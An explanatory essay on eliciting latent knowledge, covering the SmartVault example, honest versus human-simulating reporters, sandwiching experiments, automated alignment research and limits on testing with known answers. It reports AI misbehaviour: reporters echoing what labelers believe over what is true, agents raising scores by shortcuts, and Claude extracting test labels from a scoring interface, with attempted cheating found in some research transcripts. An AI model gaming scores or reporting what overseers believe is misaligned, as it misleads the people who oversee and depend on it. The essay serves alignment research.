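# Whether tests with known answers can show how AI models report knowledge no human holds

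## How knowledge-gap experiments work and why their answers are already known

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it has learned about the world, including things that the people who train it cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, is the standard statement of the problem. People train models partly by labeling or rating answers, and they can only reward answers that seem right to them. When they are mistaken, training rewards the mistake. A model could therefore have accurate information about a situation and still give the answer that its labelers would believe.

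One way to catch a model doing this is to ask it questions that its labelers get wrong. To check the model's answers, the researcher picks questions whose correct answers are available from another source, such as an expert or a document the labelers never saw. The most concerning models, however, would know things no human knows, and no other source would have those answers. Researchers disagree about how well success on questions with known answers predicts success on questions no human can answer.

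### The SmartVault

Christiano and his co-authors explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators that an AI system has to operate them. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would show if the system took those actions. People rate how good the predicted footage looks. The system searches for action sequences that would earn high ratings and executes the best one it finds.

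A powerful enough search will find sequences of actions that no person can understand. Some protect the diamond, while others let a thief swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. All of them look the same on screen and earn the same rating. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

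But the predictor correctly predicted what a compromised camera would show, and it could hardly have done that without representing the tampering somewhere. In this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues confine themselves to clear cases rather than formally defining knowledge. In these cases, the question concerns a plain fact about the world, the model understands the question, and some feature of the model's computation improves its predictions by tracking that fact.

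Christiano and colleagues propose asking the predictor questions. They give it a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training the reporter requires questions with reliable answers, so people let a weak AI whose plans they can follow run the vault, and they label what happened. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will still answer honestly when the plans become too hard for people to follow.

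This training could produce two different reporters. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, for instance, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and converts them into "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and reports what a person would conclude from them. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Of the two reporters, only the direct translator does this mapping.

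Training does not favor the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, over the human simulator. Suppose a reporter's loss rises by one for each training question on which its answer differs from the human label. If people label every question correctly, the direct translator matches every label because the labels are true, and the human simulator matches them because they are what people believe. Both have zero loss, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model to reduce its loss, may produce either. Now suppose people mislabel *k* of the questions and the predictor represents the facts correctly on all of them. The direct translator's loss rises to *k*, while the human simulator's stays at zero because it reproduces the errors. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling errors aside, since the tie is enough to make them distrust the method.

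*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the pair of reporters to introduce the problem of latent knowledge. It then proposes training a language model on evaluators of differing quality and, in deployment, asking the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve.

### Why a test needs three parties

The two reporters agree wherever people judge correctly, so they can be told apart only on questions where people are fooled. Suppose a thief has stolen the diamond and left a convincing fake on the pedestal. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. The labelers, looking at the same footage, also believe it is there, so if they do the grading, they will mark the human simulator's answer correct and the direct translator's honest answer wrong.

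A decisive test therefore needs a grader other than the labelers, who supply the mistaken judgments. The model must have some chance of knowing better, because if it is fooled too, both reporters give the same wrong answer and the experiment reveals only ignorance. The experimenter must also have the correct answers, or a way to get them, and keep them out of training. An *answer key* here means any source of those answers, such as an expert, a withheld document, a record, a later event or a program that checks proofs. A *graded gap* is a set of questions that the labelers get wrong, that the model may know the answers to and that the experimenter can grade.

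Christiano and colleagues consider using such an arrangement to train the reporter. A trusted person operates the vault by hand and tries to fool an observer. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The operator knows otherwise and can supply the right label, but a reporter that imitates the observer gets the question wrong.

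That is a real improvement, but the report still rejects it as a full solution. A reporter might be an *expert simulator*, which imitates a more thorough human who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would then pass every such question without reporting what the predictor knows. The authors also look for ways to choose between reporters by their internal structure as well as their answers. They want a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. An experimenter with the less ambitious aim of learning what actual models tend to do can still use a graded gap.

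### Three ways to make a gap

Experimenters usually make the gap in one of three ways. The simplest is to *withhold information* from the labelers. Experimenters might, for example, show the labelers only the abstract of a scientific paper, show the model the whole paper, and ask questions that the abstract leaves open or answers misleadingly. People who have read the full text then grade the answers. A time limit has much the same effect. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer questions about a short story of roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The answer key here is reliable and easy to produce, but the gap is somewhat artificial, since the labelers could close it themselves by reading on.

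Experimenters can also recruit *less expert labelers*. In Ajeya Cotra's 2021 example, people with no medical training would try to get a large language model to give the best medical advice it can, and clinicians could then judge whether they succeeded. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also a great deal of outdated research and uninformed chatter, and by default nothing ensures that it will draw on the good material. The gap between these labelers and the model is more like the one people worry about, because the labelers lack concepts as well as facts and may not recognize a good answer. It is also harder to set up, since the model has to be better than the labelers at something that matters.

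The remaining method is to *fine-tune a model to give wrong answers* to questions whose right answers the experimenter knows. For example, a researcher might take a model that can add and train it to give sums that are off by a fixed rule whenever a certain name appears in the question. Researchers call such models quirky models. The false answers in the training data stand in for labelers' mistakes. The correct sums are trivial to compute, and the model could produce them before the fine-tuning, so the researcher can check whether a given method still recovers them. The introspection adapter, a related technique described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, trains a model to report behaviors it learned during fine-tuning. When researchers have chosen the fine-tuning, they know what an honest report would contain. This gives them excellent control, but a discrepancy they introduce deliberately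 may look different inside the model from one that develops during ordinary training.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed turning the expertise gap into a general research program, called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of its labelers and that of a group of experts. In 2022, Bowman and his co-authors, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, developed the proposal into an experimental design for studying scalable oversight, which is supervision of AI systems that still works when the systems outperform their supervisors.

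In this design, non-experts try to get the model to do a task well. They may question, prompt or retrain it until they are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts look at the result only after that, and compare it with what a model achieves under careful expert supervision. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the cycle.

The experts take no part until they judge the results. Before then, the non-experts may not ask them for help or consult expert writing on the subject. An early reader of Cotra's proposal thought that many people would miss this requirement and that it was what made the problem interesting. Cotra agreed and regretted not stressing it more. Without it, the exercise is ordinary training on good labels. The requirement applies only to supervision. In the medical example, the model's initial training on internet text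 and books still included the experts' publications, which is why anyone expects it to know the answers.

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version. They hired ten people to answer 100 questions each. Five worked on the timed stories, and five on multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, many of which need specialized knowledge. Participants could talk to an AI assistant but could not retrain it, and the datasets' existing answers took the place of the experts. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided.

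One participant in each group scored higher without help than the model did at its best. On the exam questions, this participant scored 84%, against 57% for the other four. On the stories, the corresponding figures were 89% and 49%. Bowman and colleagues left both participants out of the analysis because they lacked the knowledge gap the experiment needed. Without the correct answers, the researchers could not have seen which participants were fooled.

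The larger aim is to eventually do without the experts. Bowman and colleagues write that if the program succeeds, it will produce a technique people can trust for overseeing systems that surpass the best experts, and that the technique should then work at the first attempt, with nobody to correct it. This assumes that a technique's record on questions experts can grade is a fair guide to its record on questions they cannot, and that the non-experts' confidence will still be well founded when experts can no longer correct it. Bowman and colleagues say only that success would suggest the techniques are adequate "at least in some important ways".

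Although the experts never label anything for the model, they still influence the work, because the researchers use the experts' verdicts to choose which oversight techniques to keep. After enough rounds, the surviving technique suits the kind of questions experts can grade. Repeating the exercise across many tasks would reduce that problem, but each task would need its own experts or answer key.

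### The dilemma

An experimenter can score a model's answer only with an answer key in hand at the time of scoring. Without one, the experimenter cannot distinguish an honest answer from a well-crafted imitation of human belief. The key has to come from some person, record or procedure, so any test that can be scored concerns something people could find out without taking the model's word for it. The case of concern, however, is a model that represents a truth no person knows when the question is asked, and which nothing will settle before people have to decide whether to believe the model.

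Four nested sets show where the trouble lies. Each contains the truths, on some subject, that a party knows or can readily look up:

**labelers ⊂ experimenter ⊂ all humans ⊂ model**

| Region, from the inside out | What an experimenter can do there |
|---|---|
| The labelers know it | Train on it, but not tell the two reporters apart |
| The experimenter knows it and the labelers do not | Score the model's answers: this is the graded gap |
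| Some other human knows it and the experimenter does not | Score the answers after finding that person |
| Only the model knows it | Nothing that requires an answer key |

This picture is simplified. Labelers know many things that models do not, and sandwiching experiments deliberately use experts who are better at the task than the model. The regions nest, if at all, only for questions on which the model has the truth. Questions can also move between regions. An experimenter who finds the right specialist moves a question from the third region to the second, and a scientific discovery can move one in from the outermost region, but it is then no longer an example of what only the model knows. Some answer keys blur the boundaries further. No human could have graded each move of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, but the winner of each game was known.

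Without an answer key, it is also hard to establish that the model knows anything. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of high-quality data, gets it to perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it performs poorly when simply asked. This is a sensible way to separate a model that cannot answer from one that does not, but the high-quality data consist of correct answers. In an experiment with known answers, experimenters therefore use the key both to show that the model has the knowledge and to check whether the reporter gave it. For knowledge no human holds, they would need another way to do both.

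Graded tests may still be informative about how models report knowledge no human holds. People are often right to draw conclusions about cases they cannot inspect from cases they can. But this inference has to rest on an argument, because no experiment with known answers can check it directly.

### Measurable research in 2026

The question has become more practical since AI agents began doing alignment research themselves. The agents improve fastest on tasks where they get a numerical score, and scoring usually requires an answer key.

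In an Anthropic study from earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.6 work on a graded gap. A small model played the part of the labelers and taught a larger one, and the agents looked for training methods that would make the larger model better than its teacher. The study scored each method by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

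**(student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)**

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would have with the correct labels. Every term in the formula depends on the answer key. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the paper's authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Wen and colleagues chose the problem because its results can be graded, and they conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

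Their results also show that a score can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. On the mathematics and coding tasks, the agents found solutions that used neither the weak teacher's labels nor the strong model's latent abilities. For example, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and using that pattern raises the score without eliciting anything from the strong model. On a production model, one of the better methods gained half a point, which is within the noise.

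In August, a larger Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), set agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, each measured by three to five benchmarks. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the misbehavior. Models trained with these methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven kinds of misbehavior for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method did better than the best human one, though the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results.

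These results are substantial, but Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. They warn that their findings may not extend to research on tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge. Even when a benchmark exists, its answers need to be kept from the model. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that it had recently learned Claude can cheat by extracting test labels from a remote scoring interface. A monitor also found various kinds of attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts.

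*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that hard-to-supervise tasks matter because judging whether a future model is safe involves them. These tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Agents that learn them from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. The paper describes two possible solutions. One is to supervise the hard tasks better, for instance by breaking them into parts that people can check. The other is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that good performance carries over to the hard ones. Researchers who take the second approach would have to predict how the agents will generalize, since they cannot evaluate performance on the hard tasks directly.

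## How knowledge no human holds may differ from expert knowledge

To predict how a model will generalize from questions people can grade to questions nobody can, researchers need some idea of how the two differ. When a layperson asks a model about a disease, the answer may be new to the layperson and to every labeler, but some doctor knows it and has probably published it. If the model has worked out something about the disease that no human knows, the situation differs in more ways than the lack of an answer key. Experimenters could reproduce some of these differences in a test but would struggle to reproduce others.

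### Access gaps and inference gaps

A model may know something people do not because it has seen evidence they have not, or because it draws better conclusions from the same evidence. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) separate these cases as part of a proof that training for honesty has a limit. They call a fact observable for someone who has immediate access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise.

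Neptune is an example of a difference in access. The planet is too faint for the naked eye, but astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Knowledge of the planet remained latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle, whose advantage was his telescope, found it and corrected the calculated position by one degree.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate a difference in inference with a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR feeds to a person. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a set of points. The person sees every point but can't interpret them, while the drone may have a very good idea of the size and shape of the objects around it. Both have the same data, and neither observes the objects directly. Friedl and colleagues add that an AI might also have more skill or computing power for working out what a given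 model of the world implies, though they leave this possibility aside.

An experimenter can close an access gap by giving people the evidence, but this does not close an inference gap. The gap in the SmartVault example is mostly one of inference, because people can see both the proposed actions and the predicted footage but cannot work out what the actions do. The gap between a patient and a clinician is often one of inference too, but in that case some human has already made the inference.

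### What nobody knows and what nobody could check

People can sometimes check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. If a model had worked out Neptune's position in 1840, when no person knew it, anyone with a good telescope could have confirmed the answer. Similarly, nobody may know the prime factors of a large number, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors to check them, and a proof checker can verify a proof of a new theorem.

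Other questions can't be checked before someone has to act on the answer. Whether a drug causes harm after thirty years will eventually become clear, but too late for a regulator deciding today. A plan with thousands of interacting steps may have a flaw that no reviewer would find before someone carries it out. The case of concern, in which an AI model reports knowledge no human holds, involves questions of this kind.

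Questions whose answers are unknown but checkable give experimenters a useful middle ground between questions with known answers and questions no one can check, since no person could have revealed the answers in the model's training text. They are still not a representative sample, because questions that can be checked quickly usually have clear-cut answers, and many questions about whether an AI system is safe do not.

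### Answers already in the training text

An expert's answer has probably been in print for years, and a language model has probably been trained on it or something close to it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem *pretraining leakage*. In the paper's experiments at OpenAI, small models labeled data for training much larger ones, which usually became more accurate than the small models. One of the tasks was SciQ, a set of simple science questions. The larger models' training data almost certainly included very similar questions with answers. The small models' labels may have done little more than elicit an ability the larger models had already learned from examples of people doing the task well.

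A future model might instead acquire an ability through reinforcement learning, or by finding previously undescribed structure in data. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to elicit, so leakage could make their results too optimistic. They also conjecture that leakage inflates results for prompting more than for fine-tuning, because prompting may work especially well on tasks that are likely to appear in a model's training text.

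The boundary between written and unwritten knowledge is blurry. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes people who answer each individual question correctly by tacit skill but have a poor conscious grasp of the overall pattern. When asked where the pattern reaches its maximum, they get it wrong. A model trained on enough of their answers can learn the pattern and find the maximum, which no human knew even though every data point came from a human.

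Predicting text can also take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to multiply, but a model predicting the factors has to factor each product. No model will learn to do this for very large primes from text alone, but the example shows that learning to predict human text does not by itself limit a model to human ability.

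Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a two-layer network whose pretraining has sorted its representations into low-dimensional subspaces. They prove that when a weak model specialized in one task supervises this network, the network learns the task efficiently by drawing on its pretrained knowledge, and keeps its general capabilities. The result suggests that weak labels need this structure to work, but the proof assumes the structure exists. It is an open question whether pretraining would organize an unpublished insight as neatly as a fact that appears in thousands of documents.

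Better experiments could remove most of this difference. Burns and colleagues made a start by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models pretrained on images alone, without classification labels. The newer models did significantly better than AlexNet. With language models, experimenters can filter the training text, or ask about events after the text was collected and wait for the results.

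### How easily a model can imitate its labelers

A language model spends most of its training predicting what people will write, including their mistakes. To continue a forum post about a rash by someone who knows little medicine, it has to predict what that person would get wrong. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as playing "a strange improv game" in which it pretended to be a random internet user. Such a model already has most of what it needs to become a human simulator.

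A large model has had no such practice at predicting a small one. Burns and colleagues call this difference *imitation saliency*. They worry that future models will have prominent internal representations of human behavior and will reproduce their human supervisors' errors. The strong models in their experiments may have lacked the features needed to copy weak models. Their results give the worry some support, because the strong models generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

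*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) addresses a related question: how can a student model with 60% accuracy learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%, when a perfect imitator would stop at 70%? One explanation may be that the two models know different things, so the paper measures the similarity of 12 pairs of models before training and tests whether it predicts the student's gain. Experimenters could report a similarity measure like this with their results, but it would not fully capture the problem, because a model can be very unlike the people it imitates and still imitate them well.

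This difference is also fairly easy to remove by using people as the labelers. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether their results hold when third graders supervise the strongest models. Adults without the relevant expertise would also work, and they are closer to the people who will supervise advanced systems.

### Human belief and the model's own view

A model that predicts human text benefits more from an internal feature that tracks what a person would call true than from one that tracks what is true whatever anyone thinks. The two agree on most text, and where they differ, human opinion usually predicts the next word better. A reasonable guess is that the language models of 2022 had only the first feature, and that later models would add the second as they came to understand things that the people who wrote their training text did not.

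If that is right, a method that searches an earlier model's activations for something truth-like will find the feature for human belief, and will score well on every question that informed people can answer. But the model would have no separate feature for its own view, so the high score would be little evidence of which feature the method would find in a model that has both.

The argument for expecting the second feature starts with a prompt containing twenty questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough predictor should answer the next question correctly if it can, and to do so it has to represent what a truthful and extremely knowledgeable writer would say. This makes it plausible that the model would use the truth, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could easily extract the truth from its representation. Decoding the representation might be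 complicated, and "give the answer that minimizes the loss" might be simpler for a reporter to learn than "say what is true".

Researchers also disagree about how many truth-like features a model would contain. Optimists expect a few, such as what a human would say, what the model itself concludes and perhaps what a deceptive AI would say. Ten bits of extra information would be enough to pick one out of 1,024. But the number could be much larger. Suppose a model stores *d* unrelated facts along *d* separate directions, and stores the negation of each fact as the opposite vector. For any way of labeling the facts true or false, some linear feature matches the labels and gives opposite answers to every statement and its negation. All 2^*d* possible labelings therefore pass a check for consistency under negation. Actual facts are related, so stricter consistency checks should exclude many of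 the wrong labelings, but it is unclear how many would remain.

### Truth plus noise

Much depends on whether a language model keeps the truth apart from what particular speakers say about it. If it does, then its picture of human text looks roughly like this:

**what a speaker writes = what is true + that speaker's errors**

Two readers debated this in the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, using GPT-3's uneven medical advice as an example. The first described two extremes and thought the answer lay somewhere between them. At one extreme, GPT-3 has a decent model of medicine but adds the mistakes of whichever internet user it is imitating. Its knowledge of chemistry, politics and almost everything else people discuss online would then also exceed the average person's, and the imitation would hide this. At the other extreme, GPT-3 learned medical fact and folklore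 together, without anything to distinguish the good advice. Researchers would then have nothing to elicit, and could get good advice from it only by supplying the truth themselves.

The second reader doubted that GPT-3 separated truth from error in general, but expected it to do so in some areas where the truth was simple. For example, the severity of a drug's side effects might be a function of fifteen facts about the patient, simple enough for a network of 5,000 parameters to express. A language model might learn this function from people's posts about their medication, even if medical science did not know it. The first reader agreed that someone could perhaps recover such a pattern from the statistics of the model's imitations, but did not think this would count as alignment, because it would be closer to mining a dataset than to getting a model to share what it knows.

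The two readers also disagreed about whether success in one field would predict success in others. The first thought that if GPT-3 had hidden competence in medicine, it probably had something similar in at least half of all professions as common as physicist. A method that worked for medicine would then have a good chance of working elsewhere. The second thought these areas of competence were separate, so drawing out one would give little evidence about the rest. This disagreement affects whether results would transfer to knowledge no human holds, because an experimenter with an answer key is always working in areas that some human has already explored.

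Recent experiments support part of the truth-plus-noise picture. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures who would have accepted some claims now known to be false. For Charles Darwin, one such claim was that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. The study used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to score statements as true or false, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character examples, Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity in 98% of its answers, but its scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05.

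A more intensive form of character training had a larger effect, raising the scores by 0.12. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it malicious more broadly. Scores rose by 0.28 for claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them, and the model defended false claims more than half the time when challenged.

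In ordinary role-play, then, the model's representation of something like truth stays the same when the speaker changes. But the probes were trained on what people today consider true, so this representation could be of current informed opinion rather than the facts. Tests with historical errors can't distinguish the two, because informed people now reject those errors.

The kind of noise matters too. Averaging over many speakers cancels their random mistakes, which is one reason *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* gives for expecting imitators to do better than the people they imitate. It does not cancel mistakes that everyone shares. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the contrast by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong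 one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability that the model gave to the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones:

**P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + total P(wrong))**

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, while smaller ones did not favor the correct solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, no model of any size tested favored the correct solutions, and scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. With one false rule of a different design, however, the score was somewhat above 50%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

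People's mistakes about things nobody understands yet are more likely to resemble the consistent false rule, since whole fields share the same assumptions. This makes it less likely that averaging over text will recover the truth. The experiment is a limited guide to larger systems, though. It measured what the models would write, and a model might represent a distinction that its output does not show. Also, the training data contained nothing that could expose the false rule apart from the two sets of solutions, whereas a model that also reads measurements, runs code or sees experimental results has other evidence.

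This suggests a better test of whether models separate truth from human belief. An experimenter could construct an artificial world in which every speaker makes the same mistake and the raw measurements contradict it, train a model on the speakers' statements and the measurements, and check whether the model represents the fact separately from the speakers' opinion. The experimenter would know the truth even though no text in the training data stated it.

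### Knowledge with no link to language

MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play Go, chess and video games without being given the rules. It judges Go positions better than people do, but none of what it has learned is connected to sentences. A language model could have similar knowledge. It might predict the outcome of a chemical process very accurately without computing whether the sentence "this reaction is safe" is true, because doing so would not help it predict anything.

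Experts usually have terms for what they know because they need them to teach and argue with one another, and a model that learns from their writing picks up the terms along with the facts. When a model discovers something by itself, a reporter might have to learn the whole connection between the knowledge and the words using only examples from questions that people can answer.

An experimenter can reproduce much of this. For example, they could train a reporter for a Go program on questions about positions that amateurs can judge, then test it on positions that only strong players can judge. The vision models that AlexNet supervised are a small example, since they had learned to tell images apart before anyone gave them the category names. But strong players can only grade answers about ideas they have, so nobody can write a question about a feature that the program relies on but no player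 has noticed.

### Questions that match nothing in the model's picture of the world

An ontology, in this literature, is the set of things and properties in terms of which someone describes the world. A model's ontology may differ from ours, and Christiano and colleagues call the problem of finding the correspondence *ontology identification* and treat it as a crucial part of ELK. In their main test case, the human and the predictor each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. A direct translator needs a function *f* for every human variable:

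**human variable = f(predictor's variables)**

The function that computes the diamond's location from the predictor's representation of the world is short if the predictor tracks coordinates. If the predictor instead represented the world as quantum fields, it would still contain everything needed to locate the diamond, but the calculation would be enormous, and imitating a person's judgment might be easier to learn.

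For some questions, no function maps a correct description of the world to an answer. A physicist in 1880 might have asked how fast the Earth moves through the aether. There is no aether, so the speed cannot be calculated. The honest response is to reject the question and explain what is wrong with it, but a reporter that can only fill in values for human variables cannot do that. Some of today's questions may be just as confused, perhaps including some that people most want to ask an advanced AI.

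Researchers disagree about how serious the mismatch will be. Some expect different learners to arrive at much the same concepts, which they call natural abstractions, because these are the useful ways to summarize the world. If so, translation should usually be manageable. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the opposite extreme, in which human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into the system's ontology.

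A system with no grasp of human concepts would be bad at predicting people, which is a good reason to think that a capable model will represent those concepts somewhere. But the model might use them only to represent what people think, and not to describe the facts, the way a historian of science understands the aether without believing in it. A reporter that drew on this part of the model would be a human simulator.

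Experimenters can partly reproduce the problem. Patients lack many of a clinician's concepts, so a reporter trained on patients' labels has to deal with distinctions that the patients never draw. Experimenters could go further by training the reporter on labels from people working strictly within an abandoned scientific theory, then grading its answers using the current theory. In both cases, however, the experimenters have the better concepts and can recognize a good translation. An experiment with an answer key cannot include concepts that the experimenters also lack.

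### How the usual experiments compare

Withholding information from labelers mostly creates an access gap, which reproduces few of the differences described above. The table compares this method with the other common ways of creating a gap.

| Feature of knowledge no human holds | Withholding information | Less expert labelers | Fine-tuning on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is absent from the training text | Yes, if the withheld material is new or private | Rarely, since experts publish | Rarely, since experimenters choose questions the model can already answer |
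| The labelers' errors are easy to imitate | Yes, with human labelers | Yes, with human labelers; less so with weak models | Depends on the pattern of errors the experimenter picks |
| The truth differs from what any human believes | No, a fully informed reader believes it | No, the experts believe it | No, the experimenter believes it |
| The knowledge has no link to language | Only if the model gets raw data, such as sensor readings | Only with non-language models, such as Go programs | Only with non-language models |
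| The question matches nothing in the model's ontology | No, everyone uses the same concepts | In part, since labelers lack some of the experts' concepts | No, unless the experimenter designs it in |

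## The argument that graded results cannot transfer

The need for an answer key is the basis of an argument that results on graded gaps cannot transfer, meaning that a method's success on them gives no reason to expect success on knowledge no human holds. The argument depends on the expert simulator, here taken to imitate the best-informed human. It runs as follows:

1. On every graded question, the truth and the best-informed human's answer are the same.
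2. An expert simulator therefore scores as well on graded questions as a direct translator.
3. The two reporters give different answers only when no human knows the truth.
4. Therefore no score on graded questions can tell them apart.

Suppose clinicians grade a model on a thousand medical questions that patients usually get wrong. A direct translator, which reports what the model has learned, and an expert simulator, which predicts what the clinicians would say, both answer correctly. Suppose the model has also learned from patient records that taking two common drugs together for ten years damages the kidneys, which no clinician suspects. When someone asks whether the combination is safe, the direct translator answers no and the expert simulator answers yes. The thousand questions could not have included one like this, because clinicians had to be able to grade each answer.

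### How far a graded test can move the odds

Suppose a researcher thinks that training could have produced any of three kinds of reporter: a labeler simulator (which reports what the labelers would believe), an expert simulator or a direct translator. Before the test, the researcher gives them odds of 5:3:2 (50%, 30% and 20%). These numbers are invented, but the reasoning works for any odds. If the reporter passes, the researcher applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each number in the odds by the probability that a reporter of that kind would pass.

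| | Labeler simulator | Expert simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds before the test | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability of passing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Odds after a pass | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The test has eliminated the labeler simulator and raised the probability of a direct translator from 20% to 40%. Another thousand questions of the same kind would leave the odds at 3:2 against the direct translator, because each correct answer has probability 1 under both remaining hypotheses.

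Allowing for luck and error makes little difference. If the labeler simulator has a 5% chance of getting each question right and the other two have a 95% chance, one correct answer raises the probability of a direct translator to 38%, and a second raises it to 39.9%. It never passes 40%, because graded questions cannot raise it above this limit:

**translator's prior ÷ (translator's prior + expert simulator's prior)**

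The limit depends entirely on what the researcher believed beforehand. Someone who thought expert simulators were very unlikely to arise, and so started with odds of 5:0.1:2, would end up 95% confident in a direct translator after the same test. Graded success may therefore still be worth something, but the argument shows that graded questions cannot settle the choice between these two reporters, and that any confidence about it has to come from somewhere else.

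### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a version of the argument that applies to training. They represent the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a network whose arrows show what influences what. Some nodes represent facts about the world, one represents the AI system's decision, and one represents its reward. An arrow into the decision node marks something the system can observe when it answers.

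In the first example, a system answers questions about the weather using a report that lists temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the system may be able to guess it well. But the developers see only the same report, so they cannot check the guess. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if, according to the system's own model of the world, no other answer is more probable. For a question about *Y*, the answer *y* is honest when this holds for every alternative *ŷ*:

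**P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the system observes)**

The probabilities here are the system's own, and they may be wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake and the referee follows them, the call is honest but not truthful. A second referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct report. This call is also honest, but the referee could have got it right with more accurate beliefs.

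Neither kind of mistake affects a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine the answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that for such a system, in almost all environments of the kind they study, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers is then a reasonable way to reward honesty, as long as the system stays honest on questions where nobody could reward its answers.

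Good results on tests with known answers may not carry over to questions no human can answer. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. As with the two reporters in the SmartVault, a system trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

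The general result replaces the engineer with an evaluator, which could be a person, a panel or a program. The evaluator gives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches its best guess and 0 for any other. A system that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*. A human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is human.

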